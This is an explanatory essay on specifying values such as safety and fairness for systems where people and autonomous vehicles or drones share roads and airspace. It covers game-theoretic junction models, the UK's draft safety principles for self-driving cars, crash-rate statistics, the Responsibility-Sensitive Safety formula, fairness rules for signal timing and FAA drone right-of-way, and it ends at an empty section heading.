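# Value specification and coordination in mixed systems of human and autonomous agents

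## What is a mixed system, and where do values enter it?

In a mixed system, people and autonomous machines share a resource, such as a road or low-altitude airspace, and affect one another's results. Its designer has to state what the system should protect, such as safety or fairness, precisely enough for a machine to act on the statement and for other people to check it. This is called value specification. Most of the worked cases come from road traffic, where people and machines already share the road every day.

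A woman driving home approaches a junction in San Francisco that has a traffic signal. A robotaxi, a taxi driven by software with nobody at the wheel, is approaching from the side street, and a man on the kerb wants to cross. The driver and the pedestrian are human-operated agents, which means that a person decides what each one does, though the term fits a pedestrian awkwardly. The robotaxi is an autonomous agent because software determines its moves without a person choosing each one. The signal is the coordinator, which determines who may use a shared resource, here the junction, and when. A coordinator can also be a platform, an air traffic service or a rule such as priority for traffic from the right.

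Such junctions are no longer rare. By September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its driverless service in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

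The distinction between human and autonomous agents is not always clear. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, Hubbard notes, or about 4 times per 100 rides. Many ordinary cars carry software that briefly brakes or steers when a crash is near. It is easiest to classify each move rather than each vehicle. The woman's car is a human-operated agent while she steers, but an autonomous one during the second when emergency steering takes over.

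Ride-hailing and low-altitude airspace are also mixed systems. In Austin and Atlanta, riders reach Waymo's cars through Uber, which acts as coordinator. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 300 cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta. Delivery drones share low-altitude airspace with piloted helicopters, but the parties have yet to agree on the form of coordination. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* describes a disagreement between Wing, a drone delivery firm, and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter over "strategic" and "dynamic" deconfliction, roughly the choice between separating flight paths before take-off and adjusting them in the air. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that Part 108, the US rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's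 sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

### Two places to put a value

Suppose the city wants fewer people hurt at the junction. It could make sure the robotaxi's software gives weight to safety, or it could change the signal, the speed limit and the penalties, which affect everyone. Pablo Noriega and Enric Plaza, of Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, base their account on this distinction. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, they place values either in the artificial agents' decision-making or in the coordination mechanisms that govern both humans and machines.

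Inside a machine, a value can take the form of learned behaviour, automatic behaviour such as braking for anything in the crosswalk, or explicit reasoning in which the software compares its options by how well each serves a listed value. The governing mechanism offers different tools. A barrier makes an action impossible. A norm, a rule of conduct for all participants, makes it wrong or attaches a penalty to it. A countdown display provides information without restricting the choice. The city can also put its own agents, such as traffic police, on the street to enforce the rest.

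A city can fine human drivers, teach them or redesign the road, but nobody can program them. Noriega and Plaza's *Four Settings and a Proposal*, whose running example is a city system that coordinates self-driving and human-driven vehicles, goes further and treats every participant's decision-making as opaque to the system. The system therefore has no access to a robotaxi's reasoning either. The company that runs the robotaxi does have access, and it can change how its whole fleet behaves at crosswalks with one software release. The city can also set conditions for letting the fleet in, and Noriega and Plaza mention black-box recorders with full disclosure as one example.

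Where a value is specified also affects how many agents it influences. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the company's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. A value that exists only in Waymo's software influences how only those cars drive, however well the engineers have expressed it. A speed limit influences every vehicle on the street, though less reliably.

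How much less reliably depends on the system. Noriega and Plaza assume that an action has an effect only if it complies with the system's constraints. That is close to true of a ride-hailing platform, whose software can simply decline a booking. It is plainly false of a street, where a man who steps out against the signal is in the road all the same. On roads, then, the governing mechanism works mostly through expectation and penalty, and a designer who borrows the framework has to allow for disobedience. (Researchers also write such rules as formal models of norms, in order to compare them before anyone enacts them.)

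In either place, someone first has to define the value in terms of something observable. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They proposed keeping the terms apart. In their account, values are abstract and help people form goals in a particular setting, while preferences rank the options and outcomes. At the junction, "traffic should flow" expresses a value, a certain average speed at rush hour is a goal, and choosing a longer green phase over a shorter one reveals a preference.

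Noriega and Plaza describe the translation as a series of tasks. The parties agree on labels such as "safety" or "fluid traffic" and settle what each label means in this city. They then represent each value, either as a condition that must always or never hold (gridlock must never occur, for example) or as an indicator to track, and choose the means of promoting it. Finally, they check whether the means work, whether the cost is reasonable, and whether each party is content with the result. The procedure rests on the assumption that an observer can tell from the state of the system how far it satisfies a value. This seems unproblematic for traffic flow but is less clear for courtesy or respect, which a count of stops and starts may miss altogether.

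### Objectives, equilibrium and social cost

An objective is the quantity that engineers design an autonomous agent or a coordinator to maximize or minimize. A robotaxi's objective might combine trip time with penalties for hard braking and for coming too close to people. A person also has an objective in a looser sense, usually to get home soon and unhurt, though no one wrote it down and it may change with conditions such as the weather.

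Norms differ in what keeps them in force. The law requires drivers to stop at a red light, but only habit backs the rule that a driver who was let into a queue should let in the next one. A manufacturer can also write a norm into its cars' software, and the cars then follow it whether or not anyone around them does.

An equilibrium is a state in which no participant can better meet its own objective by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be wasteful or unfair, and good intentions on one side may not shift it.

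Theorists judge the pattern as a whole by its social cost, which is the total cost to all participants, such as the sum of everyone's travel time. In models of route choice, an altruistic agent minimises this total rather than its own travel time. Real fleets have no obligation to do so. Hubbard calculates that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. An empty car takes up as much road as a full one, so those miles may have delayed other road users while shortening the wait for Waymo's customers. The regulator's data can't settle whether they did, because the answer depends on where and when the cars drove, and trips by district are redacted.

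### The game of chicken

Now switch off the signal. The woman and the robotaxi reach the junction together, and each would like the other to wait. Game theorists call this a game of chicken: each side prefers that the other give way, and the worst result comes when neither does. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, give it simple payoffs. Arriving unhindered is worth b, giving way costs c, which is less than b, and a collision pays 0. With b = 10 and c = 4, one side's payoffs are these:

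| | The other goes | The other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **You go** | 0 | 10 |
| **You give way** | 6 | 6 |

If you expect the other to go, you do better by giving way, since you get 6 instead of 0. If you expect the other to give way, you do better by going, since you get 10 instead of 6. So there are two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice, one where you go first and one where the other does, and the payoffs alone don't determine which occurs.

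In another equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the other side goes with probability p, a side earns 10(1 − p) on average by going and 6 for certain by giving way. These are equal when p = 0.4, so if both sides go 40% of the time, neither can gain by changing how often it goes. They then collide in 16% of encounters, and each averages 6, the same as it would earn by always giving way.

A payoff of 0 greatly understates the harm of a real crash. If the payoff is −990 instead, the same calculation gives p = 0.004, and collisions fall to 16 in a million encounters. The average payoff is still 6, however, because the larger penalty does not settle who goes first, and in more than 99% of encounters both sides now stop and wait for each other.

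Taking turns does settle it. Over two encounters, a participant who goes once and gives way once earns b + (b − c), or 16, which averages b − c/2, or 8, per encounter. If both sides gave way each time, it would earn 2(b − c), or 12, which averages b − c, or 6. Taking turns earns more because one concession is enough to prevent a collision, and a second reduces earnings by 4 without any further benefit.

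Turn-taking also has the separate merit of dividing the gains evenly. If the woman gave way every time, the robotaxi would earn 10 and she would earn 6 per encounter, for the same total of 16 as under turn-taking. The two arrangements therefore tie on social cost. Anyone who thinks the even one is better is appealing to fairness, and a designer who wants a machine to choose it has to specify fairness as well.

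People often take turns without help. Shirado and colleagues observe that drivers do so at junctions by tacit agreement. But *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that somebody has to concede first, with no assurance of getting anything back. Two strangers at a junction will probably never meet again, so someone else usually has to return the favour, which requires a norm.

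Alternatively, a coordinator can assign the turns, as the signal does when it is switched back on. If you face red and expect the other side to go, your best reply is to stop. If you face green and expect the other side to stop, your best reply is to go. Obedience is therefore an equilibrium even for purely selfish participants, without any change to their objectives. Setting the signal's timing still requires a value judgement. With equal green time, each side averages 8. If one side gets 70% of the green, the averages become 8.8 and 7.2, and the total is still 16. Every split of the green time has the same social cost in this simple game, so whoever sets the timer is choosing who waits.

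### Why the values are hard to specify

The payoffs above were given, but in a real system someone has to specify them, starting from vague words. McKinlay and colleagues cite the example of a self-driving car that should drive "safely and smoothly", a request that any passenger understands but that is hard to translate into machine language. The two requirements also conflict, because a car that brakes for every doubtful movement on the kerb gives a rough ride, while one that never brakes hard will eventually brake too late.

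Even a precise statement of values needs people to accept it, and they disagree. In the traffic example of Noriega and Plaza, the city's managers want a system that is safe, sustainable, inexpensive and popular. Residents want safety and fluid traffic. Car manufacturers want rules that are easy to comply with and favour self-driving vehicles over ordinary ones. Managers and residents both want safety, but they most likely mean different things by it. A traffic signal can follow only one timing plan at a time, so somebody has to combine these values into one decision rule. This step is known as aggregation, and no method of doing it is neutral about whose wishes count most.

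People also change their behaviour in response to the machines. A pedestrian has to guess what an unknown driver will do, but can learn how all the robotaxis in a fleet will behave, since they run the same software, and act on that knowledge. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models the crosswalk as a game of chicken. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the result, pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity" because autonomous vehicles are risk-averse by design. Machines can also affect how people treat one another, an effect Shirado and colleagues tested in their driving experiments. Some of the research that McKinlay and colleagues review raises the worry that long contact with autonomous agents will alter people's values. If so, the system itself could make a value specification outdated, even if the specification was accurate when it was written.

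## How can "safe" become a standard that a machine can be tested against?

Britain is turning "safe" into a legal test for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally" before it may do so on public roads. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide that decision, and ministers will also use it to judge the whole fleet's performance each year. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper of 17 June.

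Parliament wrote two aims into the Act. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. Parliament left ministers to work out what a careful and competent driver does, and how a manufacturer could show that its software drives like one.

### Three candidate standards

The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, had earlier consulted on three standards. A self-driving vehicle might have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who causes no accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver.

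The last of these standards is probably the least demanding, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but it is the easiest to compare with crash records. The no-fault standard depends on blame, so, read literally, it would pass a car that never caused a crash but also never avoided one that somebody else was about to cause. The competent and careful standard describes a way of driving. It has the advantage of being familiar, since it is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).

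*Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, records that consultees agreed automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. Some thought an improvement of 5% to 10% was enough because it would save lives at once and the technology would keep improving on the road. Others wanted a much larger improvement, pointing out that the public does not accept the deaths bad drivers cause and wants those drivers prosecuted. They also argued that a driverless bus should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than vehicles as a whole, and a new automated car with other cars that have advanced driver assistance. Groups for pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders added that reducing total casualties should not come at their members' expense, which is a question of fairness as much as of safety.

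The Commissions called the acceptable level of risk "essentially a political question" and left the choice of standard to the transport secretary, recommending that the secretary publish one against which performance could be measured. The government of the day then proposed "competent and careful". In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it. The 2026 draft keeps "competent and careful" as a minimum, although the Act would have allowed ministers to require more.

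### Ten principles

An examiner can't tick a box marked "careful and competent". The department asked for help with the definition and received 80 replies, which it summarised in a companion document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026). It also commissioned six workshops with members of the public. No agreed definition emerged, but people readily described behaviours, such as smooth control, anticipating hazards, obeying the rules, dealing well with other road users and adapting to conditions. The department built its draft on these themes and added some points that apply only to machines. Under the ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

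1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules
2. keep control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt its driving to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services
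9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

Some of these are much easier to test than others. A log of speed and position shows whether a car broke the speed limit. Predictability depends on what other people expect, so a tester has to study them as well as the car. The sixth principle is of a different kind, because no drive on a test track can show that a car improves road safety in Great Britain. That is an outcome of a whole fleet over years. (The same principle is where the draft deals with the distribution of risk, by asking vehicles to avoid a disproportionate increase for any group.)

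Under the tenth, a manufacturer that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data representing British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Comparing the vehicle with all drivers would make the standard too low.

The driving test is an obvious precedent for testing behaviour. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter version for automated lane-keeping, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Manufacturers can demonstrate behaviours in simulation, on a track and on the road before the vehicle is authorised. A list of these behaviours would also help ministers judge, after a crash, whether the vehicle had driven acceptably.

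The department then reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will improve. This is the weak step in the argument. A short test works for human learners partly because people resemble one another. Someone who notices a cyclist at one junction will most likely notice the next one too. Software, however, can fail in situations that no examiner would think to test. Some respondents warned that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. Such a flaw would be present in every car running the same software. A behavioural test for machines therefore needs to cover many more situations than a test for people, and crashes still need to be counted afterwards.

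### Why there is no numerical target

A respondent and a workshop participant each suggested a numerical standard instead. The vehicles might need to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or perform as well as the safest few per cent of them. The department decided against this. No self-driving fleet operates at scale in Britain, and trials are too small to yield statistically significant results. A fair benchmark is hard to set because risk differs between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Collision figures also become available only after collisions happen, whereas the minister has to decide beforehand.

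The amount of driving a numerical test takes depends on how low a crash rate it must establish. Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a car has driven n miles with no such crash, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

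Deaths are the hardest case because they are rare. *Automated vehicles* (2025), a response from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), gives 1,624 road deaths in Great Britain in 2023. Vehicles covered roughly 330 billion miles that year, so there was about one death per 200 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse, its maker would need 600 million miles without a death. A trial fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 950 million miles.

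Such a test would also fail most vehicles that deserve to pass. A car as safe as the current average has only a 5% chance of completing 600 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance. The calculation assumes that all the miles are alike. If the maker changes the software halfway through, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

Less severe harms happen more often, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles of driving. RoSPA's figures include more than 80 reported casualties for every death, so the equivalent distance for casualties of any severity is a little over 7 million miles, which a commercial fleet can cover quickly. Near misses are even more frequent. Many respondents wanted operators to report them, but industry respondents said they were neither useful nor practical for judging an automated driving system, and another respondent noted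 that comparable data for human drivers do not usually exist. Showing that fewer near misses mean fewer deaths would also require a separate argument, since the two may have different causes.

Numerical measures are used again after authorisation, when the transport secretary must monitor the fleet and publish a yearly report on whether it is meeting the Act's two aims. Some of the evidence that a vehicle is safe will therefore come after it is already on the road.

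### What robotaxi crash records show

The best evidence the department cites comes from Waymo's American robotaxis. In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025, against a benchmark for human drivers. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Injury crashes were 92% lower for pedestrians and 82% lower for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

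A separate study used data that Waymo provided to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million robotaxi miles with a baseline for the overall driving population. The robotaxis had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

These differences are large enough that a modest error in the baseline would not remove them. But in both cases Waymo either wrote the study or supplied the data. The department states that the fleet "caused" the fall in serious-injury crashes, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of crash rates can support. It is more careful about the baseline, concluding only that current deployments are on average doing better than an average human driver. That finding is relevant to the Act's second aim, safer roads overall. It is weaker evidence for the first, because a fleet could easily beat an average that includes drunk drivers and still be less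 safe than a careful and competent driver.

The results are also specific to one company in one country, and they predate much of Waymo's expansion. They can't settle the question of deaths, because even 56.7 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below about one per 19 million miles. That limit is more than ten times the British average.

### Too low, or too vague?

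RoSPA's main objection is that the standard is too low. It argues that machines don't get tired or distracted, so a careful and competent human should be "a floor, not a ceiling". Some respondents to the call for evidence went further and said the standard implied accepting the present number of deaths and serious injuries. The government's own road safety strategy aims to cut that number by 65% by 2035, which makes matching good human drivers look modest. DG Cities, whose research the department cites, also found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

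The department replies that careful and competent drivers are better than average, so a fleet that matched them should reduce casualties. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours respondents proposed for one also appeared in their descriptions of careful and competent driving. A higher standard would also go beyond the international rules and delay both deployment and the expected safety gains. One respondent warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around cars that seemed too cautious.

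The argument from delay is only as strong as the evidence that the delayed vehicles are safer than the drivers they would replace, which the test is supposed to establish. The argument from definition is also awkward, because the department concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The department's better defence is probably that the standard is a minimum, which ministers could raise as evidence accumulates.

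Workshop participants often found the phrase ambiguous, and a few respondents pointed out that case law supplies no absolute standard of careless or dangerous driving, and so none of careful driving. The government's answer is the list of behaviours, which helps, but much of the list's wording is vague too. The third principle, for example, calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" against hazards. An engineer could not write a braking routine from that, and although an experienced examiner could apply it to a particular drive, two examiners might disagree.

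The United Nations faces the same difficulty, because its draft regulation on automated driving also refers to a "competent and careful human driver". In May 2026 the UK proposed an explanatory note on the phrase, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). It says each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, whether by modelling a reference driver or by listing behaviours. Regulators could then see and challenge the interpretation, but the manufacturer would still write the first version of the standard its vehicles are tested against.

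### Where the rules stand

Britain's consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. A day later ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, published its support for the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The department must still lay a draft before Parliament, which must approve it before it takes effect. The wider legal framework is due in the second half of 2027.

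The UN rules are further along, but reports of their adoption need some care because, as of early December, one of the two texts could still be blocked. The UN's forum for vehicle standards voted for the rules on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which said they were expected to enter into force in about a month. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the two texts. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) sets a slower timetable for one of them, the regulation under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. That regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, which gives them until the end of January 2027.

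The UN rules don't set a maximum number of crashes per mile either. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the other text, describes that text's central requirement as a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, show that their simulations are credible, fit a data recorder and keep reporting on performance once the vehicles are on the road. Whether a vehicle passes will depend a good deal on how rigorously the approval authority examines the argument.

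### A rule with numbers in it

Some engineers have tried to define safe driving by formula instead. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Their aim was a set of rules under which a self-driving car would never be to blame for a crash. The simplest rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

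d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here d is the distance in metres, and v and u are the speeds of the following car and the lead car in metres per second. The follower's response time is ρ seconds, and a is its maximum possible acceleration during that time. The follower then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the lead car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

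The formula describes a bad case in which the lead car brakes as hard as it can. The first two terms give the distance the follower travels before it reacts, while it is still speeding up. The follower then brakes, but no harder than it is guaranteed to, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop. The last term is the distance the lead car covers while stopping, which is also available to the follower.

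For two cars travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², a response time of 1 second gives a minimum distance of 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. A response time of half a second gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m. This is close to the Highway Code's recommended two-second gap in good conditions, which is 40 m at this speed.

A regulator could check this rule without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles. A recording of the speeds and the gap shows at every moment whether the car complied, and if the assumptions hold, the follower can't run into the lead car. The guarantee follows from the equations of motion. However, the equations don't supply the values of a, b, B and ρ, and the answer is sensitive to them:

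| Assumption, with both cars at 20 m/s | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| The case above, with a 1 s response | 56.5 m |
| Response in 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Response in 1.6 s | 76.8 m |
| Lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 26.3 m |

One reply to the department's call for evidence suggested that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable response time for a human driver. With that response time, the formula would require a person to stay 76.8 m back, nearly four seconds behind the car ahead, and few people drive like that. The value of B assumes a limit on how hard the driver ahead will brake. If that driver brakes harder, or hits something and stops dead, the guarantee no longer applies. Somebody therefore has to decide how extreme a human action the machine must be ready for, which is much the same judgement about acceptable risk that the Law Commissions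 handed to ministers. The formula at least expresses that judgement as a number that other people can see and dispute.

Other drivers also respond to the gap. On a busy dual carriageway, a driver in the next lane may well move into 56.5 m of clear road. If a car 4.5 m long enters the middle of the gap, the machine is left with 26 m, less than half of what it needs. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver who cut in would be to blame for a resulting crash, but the machine still has to restore its distance. This would take about 15 seconds if it drove 2 m/s slower than the traffic, and another car may cut in during that time.

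In dense traffic, a car that kept strictly to the rule could spend much of its time dropping back as other drivers cut in, and the drivers behind it would have to slow down or overtake. Its engineers could shorten the gap by assuming that drivers ahead brake more gently, or have the car drive more assertively to discourage cutting in. Either choice would reduce the margin that the rule was written to protect.

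## What is a fair division between human-operated and autonomous agents?

Drivers who cut in ahead of a cautious self-driving car gain a little time, and its passengers lose a little. Whether that is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Several definitions are precise enough to program, and they often conflict.

Suppose a narrow airport exit has one queue of human-driven cars and one of robotaxis, and a signal lets them out in turn. The airport has three possible timetables. Under the first, drivers would wait 10 minutes and robotaxi users 2. Under the second, both groups would wait 7 minutes. Under the third, drivers would wait 9 minutes and robotaxi users 4. Switching from any of these timetables to another would shorten one group's wait and lengthen the other's.

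### Five definitions

Let H be the number of drivers and R the number of robotaxi users, h and r their waits, and G the green time in each cycle of the signal. The main candidates are:

- Equal shares: each group gets G/2.
- Shares in proportion to numbers: drivers get G × H/(H + R), and robotaxi users get the rest.
- Least total delay: the airport picks the timetable with the smallest Hh + Rr.
- Protecting the worst-off, or max-min: it picks the timetable whose longer wait, max(h, r), is smallest.
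- The largest product of gains: it picks the timetable with the largest (d − h)(e − r), where d and e are the waits that drivers and robotaxi users would face if they failed to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems.

The first two rules divide the green time. Because a wait also depends on how fast cars join the queue, we can't tell from the waits alone which timetable follows these rules. If the airport wanted equal waits, it would choose 7 and 7. With the other three rules, we can rank the timetables from the waits alone. The table assumes that the groups are of equal size and, for the product of gains, that both have the same fallback wait.

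| Waits (drivers, robotaxi users) | Sum of waits | Longer wait | Product, fallback 12 min | Product, fallback 15 min | Product, fallback 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 65 | 180 |
| 7, 7 | 14 | 7 | 25 | 64 | 169 |
| 9, 4 | 13 | 9 | 24 | 66 | 176 |

Minimising total delay selects delays of 10 and 2 minutes, while max-min selects 7 and 7. Nash's rule selects 7 and 7 if the delay without an agreement is less than 13 minutes, 9 and 4 if it is between 13 and 16, and 10 and 2 if it is above 16. Anyone who proposes Nash's rule as a neutral compromise therefore has to say what would happen without an agreement, because that assumption can decide the outcome.

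The fallbacks may also differ. Suppose both groups would otherwise wait 12 minutes, and the rule selects 7 minutes for each. If robotaxi users gain an alternative that takes 10 minutes, such as a train, the three products become 16, 15 and 18, and the rule switches to 9 minutes for drivers and 4 for robotaxi users. Drivers now wait two minutes longer because the other group has a better alternative. This plausibly describes how bargaining works, but I doubt many drivers would call the result fair.

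The other rules have awkward results too. Least total delay makes drivers wait five times as long as robotaxi users to save an average of one minute per person. Routing software creates a similar problem when it sends some cars on longer routes to reduce everyone's combined travel time. Max-min errs in the opposite direction. If a fourth timetable made drivers wait 8 minutes and robotaxi users 0, max-min would still choose 7 minutes for each, which saves drivers one minute but adds seven minutes to robotaxi users' wait. The British draft principle against a disproportionate increase in risk for any group is milder, since it limits how unevenly the burden falls but doesn't otherwise specify the division.

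Minimizing total delay also requires deciding how to weigh one group's minutes against the other's. If a driver's minute counts double, the totals become 22, 21 and 22, so 7 and 7 has the lowest total. Nash's rule does not require this weighting, because doubling the drivers' gains doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Vehicles or people?

Now suppose the queues hold six driven cars, each with one person inside, and four robotaxis, one carrying a passenger and three empty. Dividing 60 seconds of green in proportion to vehicles (6 to 4) would give the driven cars 36 seconds, while dividing it in proportion to people (6 to 1) would give them about 51.

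The count also changes which timetable has the least total delay:

| Unit counted | 10 and 2 | 7 and 7 | 9 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (6 to 4) | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| People (6 to 1) | 62 | 49 | 58 |

Two engineers could agree that the airport should minimise delay and still choose opposite timetables.

An empty car has no passengers to delay, which favors counting people over vehicles, but a customer may be waiting for it to arrive. If customers are waiting for all three empty cars, the ratio is 6 to 4 again, whereas a robotaxi that is circling because it has nowhere to park adds nobody to the count. The signal can't distinguish these cases, and the operator, which can, would gain by reporting that every empty car had a customer waiting. Counting vehicles also creates a bad incentive, because a company could claim more green time by sending more empty cars. By Hubbard's calculation,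 Waymo's cars had no rider for nearly half of their miles in California, so the choice of unit could matter a good deal.

### Who gives way in the air?

In American airspace the dispute is over priority. Small drones now have to give way to crewed aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed changing this in August 2025 as part of Part 108, its rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. A drone would have presumptive right of way over a crewed aircraft, subject to four exceptions set out in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment. The drone would still have to give way when the crewed aircraft is:

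- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a standard aircraft transmitter, or an approved alternative
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over the most densely populated areas.

The change would mostly affect aircraft that fly low over the countryside or small towns without a transmitter. In Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas, drones would also need to detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast.

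The case for the proposal is largely about cost. A drone can avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position by receiving the signal, but it needs other sensors to detect one that doesn't. Some commenters told the FAA that these sensors were prohibitively expensive and had not been shown to improve safety. A pilot could regain priority by fitting a transmitter, and many commenters supported cheaper portable devices. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against it because of the cost and burden. The proposal also has benefits for people on the ground. Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that routine long-distance flights could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

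More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters objected that priority would vary from place to place and confuse pilots, or that crewed aircraft could not practically yield to drones. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the existing rules, which base priority on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

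I think the practical objection is the stronger one. A pilot can't give way to a drone without seeing it, and a small drone is hard to spot from a moving cockpit. If the pilot doesn't see it, the drone's right of way would determine who was to blame for a collision but do little to prevent it.

The definitions of fairness conflict here. If transmitters are cheap and detection equipment is expensive, having pilots broadcast may cost the least in total. But a drone has nobody aboard, so in a collision the people physically harmed are those in the crewed aircraft and perhaps those below. Max-min, applied to the risk of death, would therefore make the drone responsible for avoiding crewed aircraft. Some commenters also thought drone operators should pay more of the cost of integration, presumably because they are the newcomers. The FAA replied that these commenters had not solved the practical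 problems that others raised.

The FAA sent its final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations, on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, written for a helicopter industry association, that the text was not yet public. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, but Ryan reported that the rule was still under review the next morning. The drone industry's association called for immediate publication, while AOPA had asked the FAA to issue a revised proposal first. The four exceptions come from the 2025 proposal, so the final version may differ.

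A regulator could also use a market instead of fixed priorities. Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues (2024) propose one for drones and air taxis in *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility*. A service provider divides the airspace into sectors, each with a limit on how many aircraft may enter, stay or leave at one time. Every aircraft receives a budget of "air-credits", an artificial currency, and sees a price for using each sector at each time. It then picks the flight it prefers within its budget. The provider adjusts the prices until demand fits the limits, and only a full sector has a price above zero.

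Such prices may not exist when each aircraft needs a complete flight path. The method therefore first computes fractional allocations, in which an aircraft might receive 0.7 of its preferred path. It then ranks the aircraft by those fractions and assigns whole paths in that order, as capacity allows.

Because operators spend credits rather than dollars, a rich company has less of an advantage. But each vehicle gets its own credits, so if every budget were equal, a company requesting fifty flights would have fifty times as many credits as a company requesting one. This again raises the question of whether to count vehicles or companies. A light aircraft that never requests a flight path would be outside the market, so somebody would still have to decide who gives way to it.

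### Who gets the passenger?

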